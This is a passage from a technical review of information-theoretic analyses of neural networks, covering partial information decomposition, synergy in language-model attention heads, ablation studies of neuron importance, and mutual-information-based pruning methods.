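Feature-specific Information Transfer, a related method from neuroscience, measures how much information about one feature passes between two brain regions. *An information-theoretic quantification of the content of communication between brain regions* (2023) introduces the method, which combines the principle behind Granger causality with a chosen feature so that it can show what information an influence carries. It would need changes to work in a feedforward network, because each neuron there computes only once per input and has no past activity to compare with.

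Physicists have tracked a different kind of information about a chosen quantity, called Fisher information. According to TU Wien CAIML, a research centre in Vienna, *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks* presents a technique for following it through a network during training. Fisher information measures how precisely noisy data can determine a continuous quantity, such as an object's position. If its value is $F$, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below $1/F$. For example, a neuron that outputs the position plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 has a Fisher information of 100, so no unbiased estimate from it can have a standard deviation below 0.1. Adding a second such neuron with independent noise raises the total to 200. Fisher information suits problems where the aim is to estimate a number precisely, but it does not apply to a yes/no label, because a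 label cannot change by a small amount.

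## Information that neurons carry jointly or in duplicate

The M-information flow score gives a neuron full credit for information it carries only jointly with others, and it never lowers a neuron's score for duplicating another. Partial information decomposition (PID) separates these cases by splitting the information two neurons carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. But the standard quantities of information theory don't determine the split, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and they disagree about which one to use. The prominent finding that the middle layers of language models form a "synergistic core" may depend on that choice.

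### Three equations and four unknowns

Williams and Beer proposed PID in 2010. The target $Y$ can be a label, a later neuron or anything else that neurons $X_1$ and $X_2$ have information about. The redundant part $R$ is available from either neuron alone, the unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ from only one of them, and the synergistic part $S$ only from both together:

$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1;Y) &= R + U_1\\ I(X_2;Y) &= R + U_2\\ I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= R + U_1 + U_2 + S \end{aligned}$$

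Researchers can estimate the three values on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. The equations fix only the balance between redundancy and synergy, called the co-information:

$$R - S = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y).$$

If the co-information is 0.2 bits, there could be 0.2 bits of redundancy and no synergy, or 0.5 bits of redundancy and 0.3 bits of synergy.

Most researchers also want none of the four parts to be negative. The redundancy must then be at least as large as the co-information and no larger than the information in the less informative neuron. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that these limits determine the redundancy only if one neuron has no information about the target, or none beyond what the other has. For all other pairs, the redundancy depends on the definition. Two exact copies are therefore purely redundant,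 and the two coins in the XOR example purely synergistic, under any definition within these limits.

### The AND gate

The neuron $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ from the SHAP example is an AND gate. Its inputs are two independent fair coins, and it outputs 1 only when both are 1. The two coins together determine the output, so they provide all 0.811 bits of its entropy. Each coin alone provides 0.311 bits of information about the output. The co-information is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189 bits, so the synergy is at least 0.189 bits, and the redundancy is between 0 and 0.311 bits.

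Williams and Beer's own definition, $I_{\min}$, considers each value of the target separately. It takes the information that the less informative neuron has about that value, then averages over the values:

$$R = \sum_y P(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i), \qquad I(Y{=}y;X_i) = \sum_x P(x \mid y)\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}.$$

When the output is 1, both coins must be 1. Seeing a 1 on either coin raises the probability of that output from 0.25 to 0.5, which gives 1 bit. When the output is 0, a given coin is 0 two thirds of the time, which makes the output certain and gives 0.415 bits. In the other third of cases the coin is 1, which makes the true output less likely and gives −0.585 bits. The average when the output is 0 is therefore 0.082 bits. These values are the same for both coins, so the redundancy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. That leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

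Two independent coins can be redundant as inputs to the gate, because a zero on either one is enough to determine the output. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) calls this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from the gate and not from any connection between the inputs.

Other definitions divide the same 0.811 bits differently. Griffith and Ho's measure is the most information a third variable can have about the output while having none once we know either coin. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) calculates that the best such variable is whether at least one coin is 1, which gives 0.123 bits. Van Santen and colleagues give the other values of $R$ in the table.

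| Measure | How it sets $R$ | Redundant | Unique to each coin | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | Smallest value that keeps every part non-negative | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| $I_{\text{dep}}$ | Compares models that match only some of the pairwise relations | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Griffith and Ho | Best third variable | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| $I_{\min}$ | Smaller value for each output | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
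| BROJA | Changes how the inputs relate to each other until their joint information is lowest | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MMI | Information in the less informative input | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

### Why no definition has won

A well-known flaw of $I_{\min}$ and MMI (minimum mutual information) is that they can count different information as redundant when two neurons have the same amount of it. In the toy network of two coin flips, neurons 1 and 3, which copy coins $A$ and $B$, each have 1 bit about the output $A + 2B$, and together they have 2. The natural answer is 1 unique bit each, which BROJA, $I_{\text{dep}}$ and Hi-Fi give, but $I_{\min}$ and MMI give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

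One remedy is to require that independent neurons have no redundancy about a target that just records them both, but with three neurons this can make part of the decomposition negative. Suppose the neurons carry $A$, $B$ and whether $A$ and $B$ differ, and the target records all three. Any two of these neurons are independent, and they determine the third. Under the requirement, each neuron would have 1 bit that no other neuron duplicates. These 3 bits exceed the target's 2 bits of entropy, so a negative part must offset the excess.

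In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 measures and find no consensus on which is best. They also prove that no measure satisfying Williams and Beer's original conditions can have a chain rule for the target.

| Order | Redundancy about the first item | Redundancy about the second, given the first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
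| Whether they differ, then $A$ | 0 bits | 1 bit, because each coin now reveals the other | 1 bit |
| $A$, then whether they differ | 0 bits | 0 bits, because coin $A$ has nothing to add | 0 bits |

So we can't decompose the information about a layer one output neuron at a time and add up the results.

### The number of terms

With more than two neurons, combinations of redundancy and synergy appear. *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) decomposes the information from three types of input to a neuron, and one of the terms is information that each of the three pairs of inputs provides synergistically. The number of terms grows extremely fast with the number of inputs, following the Dedekind numbers.

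| Neurons | Terms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 |

Riedl and Rosas (2026) consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables (*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*). Researchers can calculate selected terms for larger groups, but most results for networks come from pairs.

### Redundancy and synergy during training

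Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, applied PID to 100 restricted Boltzmann machines, each with 20 hidden neurons and trained to classify handwritten digits. These two-layer networks are not feedforward, and each neuron switches on or off at random with a probability that depends on the other layer. At many points in training, they sampled pairs of hidden neurons and decomposed the information each pair carried about the digit, using $I_{\min}$ to measure redundancy. They then subtracted the average obtained on shuffled data.

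Early in training, most of the information in a pair of neurons was redundant. Later, as neurons specialised, most of it was unique. Synergy rose steadily throughout. Two newer redundancy measures gave qualitatively identical results, so the pattern doesn't come from the flaw in $I_{\min}$. Partway through training, the neurons split into two groups. About half kept gaining information about the digit, while the information in the rest fell back to low values, even though the network as a whole kept improving.

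Tax and colleagues linked this to the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported. The link is loose because Tax and colleagues did not examine how the weight updates changed, which was part of the evidence for those phases. The transition also came very early in training.

Their tests on fully trained networks are more relevant to methods based on pairs. They compared networks with 20 to 500 hidden neurons, examining groups of up to 12 neurons. For each group size, they found the network size at which synergy made up the greatest share of the information, and this network size was larger for larger groups. Methods based on pairs may therefore miss more of the joint information in large networks than in small ones.

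Later studies used other kinds of network. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) applies PID to classifiers that round their own activations, which avoids the infinite information values that arise in continuous networks. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) describes two ways a network can learn two tasks. The network can use separate neurons for each task, which relies on unique and possibly redundant information, or the same neurons for both, which relies on synergy. According to Riedl and Rosas, synergy grows as networks learn more diverse tasks.

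### A synergistic core in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for synergy between attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier tokens. They studied models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model wrote 100-token answers to 60 prompts, which ranged from grammar corrections to short stories. Each head outputs a vector at every token, and the researchers reduced this vector to a single number, its length.

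They then used integrated information decomposition (ΦID), an extension of PID to two sources and two targets. The sources are two heads' activity at one token, and the targets are the same heads' activity at the next. Any of the four kinds of information can turn into any of the four at the next token, which makes 16 terms. They used only the terms for redundancy that stays redundant and synergy that stays synergistic. For each head, they averaged each term over all pairs that included it. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and scored each head by the difference between its two ranks.

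Heads in the middle layers had the highest scores, and those in early and late layers had the lowest. This held in every model family, including for the experts in DeepSeek. To test whether the architecture alone could produce the pattern, the researchers analysed saved versions of another model, Pythia-1B, from different points in training. The scores looked random at the start of training, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually.

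They also tested whether high-scoring heads matter more for what the models do.

| Intervention | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off more and more heads or experts | Most synergistic first, or random order | Predictions of the next token changed more with the synergistic order |
| Add noise to the top quarter by synergy | Redundant or random heads or experts | Accuracy on mathematics problems fell most for synergistic ones and least for redundant ones |
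| Train half the heads by reinforcement learning | Synergistic, redundant or random half | Synergistic half did best, by about 1.4 standard deviations over random and 5.0 over redundant |
| Train half the heads on worked solutions | Synergistic, redundant or random half | No significant difference |

The training experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs per condition. All four tests also confound synergy with depth, because synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers. Switching them off concentrates the damage there, while switching heads off in random order spreads it over the whole model. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would separate the two effects.

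### Unrelated heads can look synergistic

It isn't clear which redundancy measure the study used. Its methods section names $I_{\min}$, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. Liardi and colleagues note that the two measures agree for Gaussian variables when the target is a single number, but in ΦID the target is a pair of numbers.

Both measures have the flaw that appeared with $A + 2B$, and it has a large effect here. Suppose two heads are independent, and each head's activity at one token carries 0.5 bits of information about its own activity at the next. Together they carry 1 bit about their joint future. MMI counts 0.5 bits as redundant because both heads carry that amount. Solving for all 16 terms gives the values below.

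| Terms | MMI | A measure that gives unrelated heads no redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy that stays redundant | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Synergy that stays synergistic | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information that stays unique to the same head | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All other terms | −1 bit | 0 bits |

With MMI, this pair appears to have a full bit of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, which would give both heads a high score. A high score could therefore mean only that a head's activity is predictable from token to token and independent of other heads. Removing such a head would probably do more damage than removing one with near-duplicates, so the ablation results don't rule this explanation out. It would still be interesting if training made the middle heads more independent, but that would show specialisation rather than synergy. Repeating the analysis with a measure from the last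 column would test this explanation directly.

### What pairs of heads leave out

A pairwise analysis cannot detect information that requires three or more heads, like the message masked with two random bits. Averaging over partners can also hide synergy between particular heads. In a model with 300 heads, a head with 1 bit of synergy with one partner and none with the other 298 would average 0.003 bits. Riedl and Rosas similarly note that the synergistic core reflects how common pairwise synergy is, not the full set of higher-order interactions.

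The findings also don't transfer directly to a graph of neurons. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduce each head's many-dimensional output to its length, which stays the same if the vector reverses direction, even though later layers may respond very differently. They acknowledge this simplification and note that they did not measure the MLP layers, which contain the neurons discussed in earlier sections. Their method also needs a sequence of activity over time, so ordinary PID with the label as the target would suit a feedforward classifier better.

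In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) recorded which token each head attended to most in 500 mathematics word problems, then computed the co-information of triples of heads in the same layer (the first layer in GPT-2 and BERT). Every triple had more redundancy than synergy, which seems to support the finding that early layers are redundant.

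A sampling problem seems more likely. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT appeared to share 6.215 nats, which is $\ln 500$. This is the maximum for 500 samples, and even unrelated heads reach it when every sample is different. The same problem could also explain the GPT-2 example, in which heads 0, 1 and 2 have a net redundancy of 5.403 nats. If heads 0 and 2 and all combinations of heads are at the maximum, the other terms cancel and the net redundancy equals the entropy of head 1. Head 1 does have lower entropy than the others, and the lowest pairwise values in that layer are about 5.4 nats. The study is therefore not good evidence about redundancy in early layers.

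### Synergy as a test for emergence

Riedl and Rosas want to use PID to settle when an AI system's behaviour counts as emergent. AI researchers often call a capability emergent when they can't trace it to individual components, but they rarely define the term. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. This criterion would make claims of emergence testable, and it wouldn't depend on how a benchmark awards points.

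However, it rules out very little as a necessary condition. The neuron that computes $2X_1 + X_2$ with a small amount of noise has 4.48 bits of joint information with its inputs, and at least 3.17 of these are synergistic under any non-negative definition, but few people would call adding two numbers emergent. The synergistic core, which Riedl and Rosas present as an example of their approach, doesn't meet the condition as stated, because its target is the heads' own activity at the next token. Using the correct answer to a problem as the target would be closer to what they propose.

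Claims about synergy would be easier to judge if researchers also reported the co-information, which needs no definition of redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues show that when co-information is negative, every non-negative decomposition of two sources contains synergy. When it is zero or positive, any synergy found depends on the chosen measure. The two unrelated heads fall into this second case because their co-information about their joint future is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 bits.

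## Whether a neuron's information predicts the effect of removing it

Measuring every neuron's information about the class takes one pass over a labelled dataset, but measuring what each neuron contributes takes a separate experiment per neuron. If information predicted contribution, researchers could use it to find the important neurons without those experiments. They have tested this by removing neurons and measuring the damage. Within a single layer of ReLU neurons, removing the more informative ones usually does more damage, but across layers the relation is weak or even reversed. Pruning studies try similar ideas on much larger networks, but their results are harder to interpret because most of them retrain the network afterwards.

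### Selective neurons that hardly matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether image classifiers rely on the neurons that respond to one class. They scored each neuron with a selectivity index,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. The index is 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class and 0 for a neuron with the same average for all of them. They then set each neuron to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the loss on test images changed. In convolutional networks they did this with whole channels.

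In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective channels were also no more important than others. The selectivity index gives a low score to neurons with some information about many classes, so the researchers repeated the analysis with mutual information and got similar results.

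Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, which standardises each neuron's total during training, made channels less selective but raised their mutual information with the class. Networks trained with it withstood the removal of channels much better. The researchers warned that studying highly selective neurons could be a misleading way to understand a network.

### Removing neurons in order of information

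*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) tested the same claim on fully connected networks. Each design below lists the number of inputs first and the number of classes last.

| Data | Design | Networks per setting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784–100–100–10 | 50 |
| FashionMNIST (images of clothing) | 784–100–100–10 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072–250–500–250–500–10 | 35 |

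They trained each design with ReLU and with sigmoid neurons. They also varied the training method, using no regularisation, a penalty on large weights, dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), or dropout with batch normalisation.

To measure information, they reduced every activation to one bit, recording whether a ReLU neuron was above zero or a sigmoid neuron was above 0.5. This loses detail but makes the information easy to estimate. With two activation values, ten classes and 12,000 validation images, the expected bias of the estimate is about 0.0004 nats. Finer bins hardly changed the results.

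They ranked neurons by three scores. The first two were entropy and mutual information with the class. The third, Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity, measures how far knowing the class can shift the distribution of the neuron's activation $T$, using whichever class $y$ shifts it most:

$$\max_y \sum_t P(t \mid y)\log\frac{P(t \mid y)}{P(t)}.$$

The mutual information is the average of this sum across all classes, rather than its largest value. The next table shows how the scores differ for on/off neurons when ten classes are equally common.

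| Neuron is on for | Selectivity index | Entropy | Information about the class | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Five classes | 0.38 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Half the images of every class | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Removing a single neuron often has no visible effect because other neurons duplicate it, so the researchers used cumulative ablation. They set the lowest-ranked neuron to zero, then the two lowest, and so on, measuring the error on test images at each step. They repeated this starting from the highest-ranked neuron and in random order. If a score reflects importance, removing low-scoring neurons first should do less damage than removing neurons in random order, and removing high-scoring neurons first should do more.

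Mutual information did not predict the effect of removing a neuron when all the neurons in an MNIST network were ranked together. Removing the least informative neurons first did slightly more damage than removing neurons at random in networks trained with a weight penalty, and far more in those trained with dropout. But when each layer was ranked separately in ReLU networks trained without batch normalization, removing the least informative neurons first generally did less damage than a random order, and removing the most informative first did more. KL selectivity was a less consistent predictor. In the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, removing the least selective neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random.

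### Simpson's paradox

The two results are compatible because layers differ in both information and importance. First-layer neurons detect general features, so each has little information about the class, but the second layer cannot work without them. In the dropout networks, most first-layer neurons had less information than any second-layer neuron. Removing neurons in order of their rank across the whole network therefore eliminated almost all of the first layer before any of the second.

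Six invented neurons show how this reverses the correlation:

| Layer | Information about the class | Accuracy lost if removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 bits | 4 points |
| First | 0.10 bits | 5 points |
| First | 0.15 bits | 6 points |
| Second | 0.40 bits | 0.5 points |
| Second | 0.45 bits | 1 point |
| Second | 0.50 bits | 1.5 points |

Within each layer, removing a neuron with more information always does more damage, so the rank correlation between information and damage is 1. Across all six neurons, it is −0.54. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

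Amjad and colleagues argue that the paradox reconciles their findings with those of Morcos and colleagues. I think it does only in part, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer separately. In their convolutional networks, the later layers showed no relation, and most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers, which mixing layers can't explain. Batch normalization might explain it, since those networks used it and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relation in their own networks that did. The methods also differed, since Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and Amjad and colleagues removed them cumulatively.

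### More information per neuron, less per layer

In the MNIST and FashionMNIST networks, second-layer neurons typically had more information about the class than first-layer neurons. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies only to whole layers.

Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and the first layer has nine neurons, each of which matches the flip 70% of the time, with independent errors. The second layer also has nine neurons, and each outputs the majority vote of the first layer. The network's answer is the majority vote of the second layer, which is right 90.1% of the time.

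| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Information in each neuron | 0.119 bits | 0.535 bits |
| Information in the whole layer | 0.642 bits | 0.535 bits |
| Accuracy after setting one neuron to zero | 87.4% | 90.1% |

Each second-layer neuron has over four times as much information as a first-layer neuron because it combines evidence that the first layer spreads over nine neurons. The second layer as a whole has less information than the first because it no longer shows how close the vote was. The second-layer neurons are exact copies of each other, so removing one makes no difference, despite how much information it has.

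Amjad and colleagues likewise attribute the rise in information per neuron to growing redundancy. In their FashionMNIST networks, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of the second layer's 100 neurons had a negligible effect.

### Where the ranking breaks down

The last two hidden layers of the CIFAR-10 network show how redundancy limits any ranking of single neurons.

| Hidden layer | Total neurons | Enough for full performance | Removals needed to destroy performance |
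|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 250 | About 70 | About 70 |
| Fourth | 500 | 100 | About 250 |

In the third layer, about 70 neurons are active, and the classification depends entirely on them. In the fourth, 100 of the roughly 250 most informative neurons are enough for classification, but removing 100 doesn't disable the network because the others can still support it. Whether a neuron is necessary therefore depends on which others are still present, which a score calculated from one neuron's activations doesn't measure.

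Ranking was also little better than a random order in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Neurons there had high entropy but little information about the class, which the researchers interpret as a sign of synergy. They suggested addressing this with partial information decomposition, which others later applied to attention heads. If one class is easy to recognise, every neuron may get its KL selectivity score from that class, and the highest-ranked neurons may be unable to tell the other classes apart.

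In sigmoid networks, a neuron's information was very weakly related to its importance. Networks trained with batch normalization and dropout withstood random removal of neurons better, and ranking the neurons before removing them made little difference. Their neurons also had higher information values, so greater redundancy is a plausible explanation, but Amjad and colleagues did not test it.

Results can also depend on how researchers remove a neuron. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general, since the better choice varied with the layer and the training method.

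Overall accuracy can also hide large effects on single classes. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others on the image classifier AlexNet. Removing the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a class lowered the probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average.

Even a perfect ablation experiment doesn't show what role a neuron had during training. Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that ablation cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons in the first place, so they added a term to the training objective that raises or lowers selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), their follow-up work found that raising selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors), while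 lowering it made them more robust to natural distortions. The 2023 paper itself found that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs, so a neuron that the trained network can do without may still have helped it learn.

### Pruning by dependence between layers

Pruning tests the same idea at a larger scale. NIF's removal of silent neurons was an easy case, and the fairness experiments with M-information flow used at most six neurons per hidden layer. Later pruning methods must choose which active parts to remove from networks with millions or billions of parameters.

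*MINT* (Ganesh, Corso and Yasaei Sekeh, 2020) scores each connection between filters in consecutive layers by how strongly the two filters' activations depend on each other, given the activations of all other filters in the earlier layer. It measures this dependence with geometric mutual information, a measure related to mutual information that runs from 0 to 1 and that it estimates without first estimating probabilities. MINT sets the weights of all connections that score below a threshold to zero, then retrains the network once. To save computation, it scores groups of consecutively numbered filters together, although the numbering is arbitrary.

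Conditioning on the rest of the layer excludes false links caused by common drivers, but two neurons that are exact copies of each other then both score zero. The same problem arose in the search for a definition of M-information flow. MINT calculates all the scores before removing anything, so in principle it would remove both copies. The scores were also not comparable between layers, and a high threshold could remove an entire layer, so Ganesh and colleagues capped the share of each layer that MINT could remove.

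The table compares MINT with some other pruning methods. "Smallest weights" means removing the filters with the smallest total weight, a form of magnitude pruning.

| Network and data | Method | Parameters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | None | 0% | 93.98% |
| | Smallest weights | 64.00% | 93.40% |
| | MINT | 83.43% | 93.43% |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | None | 0% | 92.55% |
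| | Smallest weights | 13.70% | 93.06% |
| | MINT | 55.39% | 93.02% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | None | 0% | 76.13% |
| | ThiNet | 51.45% | 71.01% |
| | MINT | 49.62% | 71.05% |

On CIFAR-10, MINT removed many more parameters than magnitude pruning with about the same accuracy. But the two methods never removed the same amount, and the comparison doesn't include random removal. On ImageNet, MINT performed about as well as ThiNet, which selects filters by how well the next layer's outputs can be reconstructed without them. The pruned networks were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

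In *Layer-wise Model Pruning based on Mutual Information*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2021) prune backwards from the output. They keep the neurons in the last hidden layer with the most information about the outputs, then the neurons in the layer before with the most information about the neurons just kept, and so on down to the input. Within each layer they add neurons one at a time, using the relevance-minus-redundancy rule from feature selection. The best weight for redundancy was 0.4, whereas NIF uses 0.0005. They assume that activations are Gaussian, which lets them calculate mutual information from covariances for thousands of neurons.

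They tested the method on an English–French translation model with 1.1 billion parameters. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Movement pruning removes weights according to their gradients during training.

| Parameters kept | Mutual information | Magnitude | Movement | Trained at that size from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.4 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
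| 8.5% | 39.6 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| 3.2% | 34.9 | 32.3 | 33.6 | 32.4 |

The full model scored 43.3. This comparison is better evidence than MINT's because all the methods kept the same share of parameters, and the advantage over magnitude pruning grew from 0.7 to 2.6 points as the model shrank. In English–German translation the advantage was smaller, and L0 pruning did equally well at the smallest size. Fan and colleagues discuss random pruning only in terms of speed.

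In their tests on a question-answering model, pruning the upper layers less than the lower ones gave a slightly higher score than the reverse (87.9 against 87.2). By contrast, Amjad and colleagues had expected deeper layers to tolerate more pruning, and MINT pruned the later layers of its CIFAR-10 networks the most. Which layers are most redundant probably depends on the architecture and the task.

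### Preserving information and removing blocks

*Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) presents MIPP, a method that aims to remove neurons without reducing the mutual information between adjacent layers. MIPP evaluates each neuron against those still in the network. This avoids MINT's problem with duplicates, because once one copy is removed, the other is no longer redundant.

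They prove that if pruning leaves this mutual information unchanged, some function can reconstruct the next layer's activations from the remaining neurons, and they conclude that retraining can recover the network's performance. The proof holds only if the information values are finite. Suppose a layer has two independent Gaussian neurons and the next layer copies both. Each neuron alone and the two together share infinite information with the next layer, but no function of the first neuron can recover the second. Even when the values are finite, the reconstruction function may be too complicated for a single layer of weighted sums to compute.

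Averaged over pruning levels, networks pruned with MIPP were more accurate than those pruned with the best of the other methods tested, which included repeated magnitude pruning. Westphal and colleagues attribute this to layer collapse, in which pruning deletes an entire layer and leaves a network that cannot be trained. The other methods were much more likely to cause this when removing a large share of the network. So at least part of MIPP's advantage comes from how many neurons it removes from each layer, not which ones. MIPP also works on untrained networks, where the dependence between layers cannot reflect anything learned.

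*MI-PRUN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual rule by removing the blocks of a language model whose input and output share the most mutual information. Each block adds an update to its input, so a block that changes little has an output that shares a lot of information with the input. An algorithm then swaps neighbouring blocks in and out of the selection, because blocks that seem unimportant separately can matter together.

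A block can have high mutual information between its input and output and still do a lot. For example, a block that reversed the sign of every number would preserve all the information but completely change what later blocks receive. Because a block's input for a whole text determines its output exactly, every block would look redundant if the mutual information were computed exactly. The ranking must therefore come from how the method estimates or summarises the activations.

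The next table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks. ShortGPT, the comparison method, removes blocks whose output points in almost the same direction as their input.

| Model | Parameters removed | Full model | ShortGPT | MI-PRUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 15.3% | 65.91% | 51.67% | 63.15% |
| Llama2-13B | 24.4% | 70.62% | 57.11% | 62.74% |
| Qwen-7B | 13.1% | 74.51% | 65.13% | 65.36% |
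| Qwen-14B | 15.6% | 76.93% | 66.06% | 73.64% |

The averages exaggerate the difference for Llama2-7B. On the four benchmarks of common sense and science questions (Winogrande, PIQA and two versions of ARC), MI-PRUN leads ShortGPT by only 1.4 points, compared with 11.5 points over all ten benchmarks. Much of the rest comes from classification tests on which ShortGPT's model scored at or below chance. On one of these, WSC, MI-PRUN scored 63.46% and ShortGPT 36.54%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always no. The full model scored only 54.81%, so this test is probably a poor measure of which blocks matter. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with magnitude pruning or with removing random blocks.

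### What retraining hides

Retraining changes what a pruning experiment measures. In the toy network of two coin flips, hidden neurons 1 and 2 both copy $A$, but only neuron 1 has a non-zero weight to the output.

| Neuron removed | Output before retraining | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes for half the inputs | Fully restored, because neuron 2 takes over |
| 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
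| 3, the only copy of $B$ | Changes for half the inputs | Cannot be restored |

Testing a network right after removing neurons shows which ones it used, while testing it after retraining shows which ones the remaining neurons can replace. Mutual information is better suited to predicting the result after retraining, because it measures what activations contain regardless of how later layers weight them. A pruning method can therefore work well even if its scores are a poor guide to how the original network reached its answers.

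Retraining can also add improvements unrelated to the selection. ResNet56's accuracy rose from 92.55% to 93.02% after MINT removed over half its parameters. Fan and colleagues reset 60% of the neurons in their full translation model and retrained them while keeping the others fixed, which raised its BLEU score from 43.3 to 43.9. They attribute the gain to replacing irrelevant neurons, but resetting a random 60% might have had the same effect, and they don't report that control. It is also unclear how much retraining their main comparison involved. The heading "without retraining" seems to mean only that they didn't relearn the removed neurons, and their iterative version does retrain the ones it keeps.

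The most informative control would be to remove the same number of neurons from each layer at random and then retrain for equally long. It would probably do well. Westphal and colleagues cite studies of three methods that prune before training, in which shuffling the weights within each layer hardly affected performance except at extreme levels of pruning. For those methods, the share of weights removed from each layer mattered more than which weights were removed. Also measuring accuracy before retraining would show how much the original network had relied on the removed neurons.

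### Layers that a model does better without

Removing layers from a language model can improve its answers without retraining. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) studied TALE, which repeatedly removes the layer whose removal most improves accuracy on a chosen task, until no removal helps. For a Llama model trained further on mathematics, no removal improved its 87.5% accuracy on MATH500, a test close to that training. On MMLU's mathematics questions, removing five layers raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%. Removing the same layers lowered its accuracy on MATH500, so a layer's importance depends on the inputs.

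Sharma and colleagues considered whether mutual information could explain which layers TALE removes. They estimated each layer's information about the answer by training classifiers to predict the answer from the layer's activations. The estimate dropped sharply at several layers, and removing the layers TALE selected raised it in the next layer. This suggests that the removed layers were bottlenecks, but TALE also removed layers that had increased the estimate. The researchers concluded that mutual information doesn't explain which layers TALE removes.

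Although the true information about the answer in a layer's activations for the whole text can never rise from one layer to the next, a classifier's estimate of it can, because a layer may make the information easier to read. So the finding counts against a practical estimate of readable information, but not against every information measure. It is still a problem for anyone hoping to choose layers this way, since classifiers are one of the few estimators that work at this scale.

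### Hub neurons in a spiking network

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) relates a neuron's information about the class to its position in a graph of dependences between neurons. It uses a spiking network trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. Neurons in a spiking network either fire or stay silent at each time step. The researchers linked neurons in consecutive layers if they fired together significantly more often than in shifted copies of the recordings. In the last spiking layer, neurons with more links tended to have more information about the class, and a distinct group of hubs had both many links and a lot of class information.

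The input's class could produce this pattern by driving many neurons at once. A neuron that responds strongly to one class will fire together with every earlier neuron that responds to the same class, whether or not it receives input from them. Its many links and its high class information may then both result from its strong response to that class. The paper does separate directly connected neurons from the rest, and it attributes the remaining links to shared features learned during training.

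The researchers also showed the network adversarial images. Neurons with more class information largely kept their usual response to the combined firing of the neurons linked to them, while the responses of less informative neurons varied much more. This shows that the informative neurons are stable, but not that the network depends on them. The researchers report no experiment in which they removed hubs, and they name causal perturbations as a next step.

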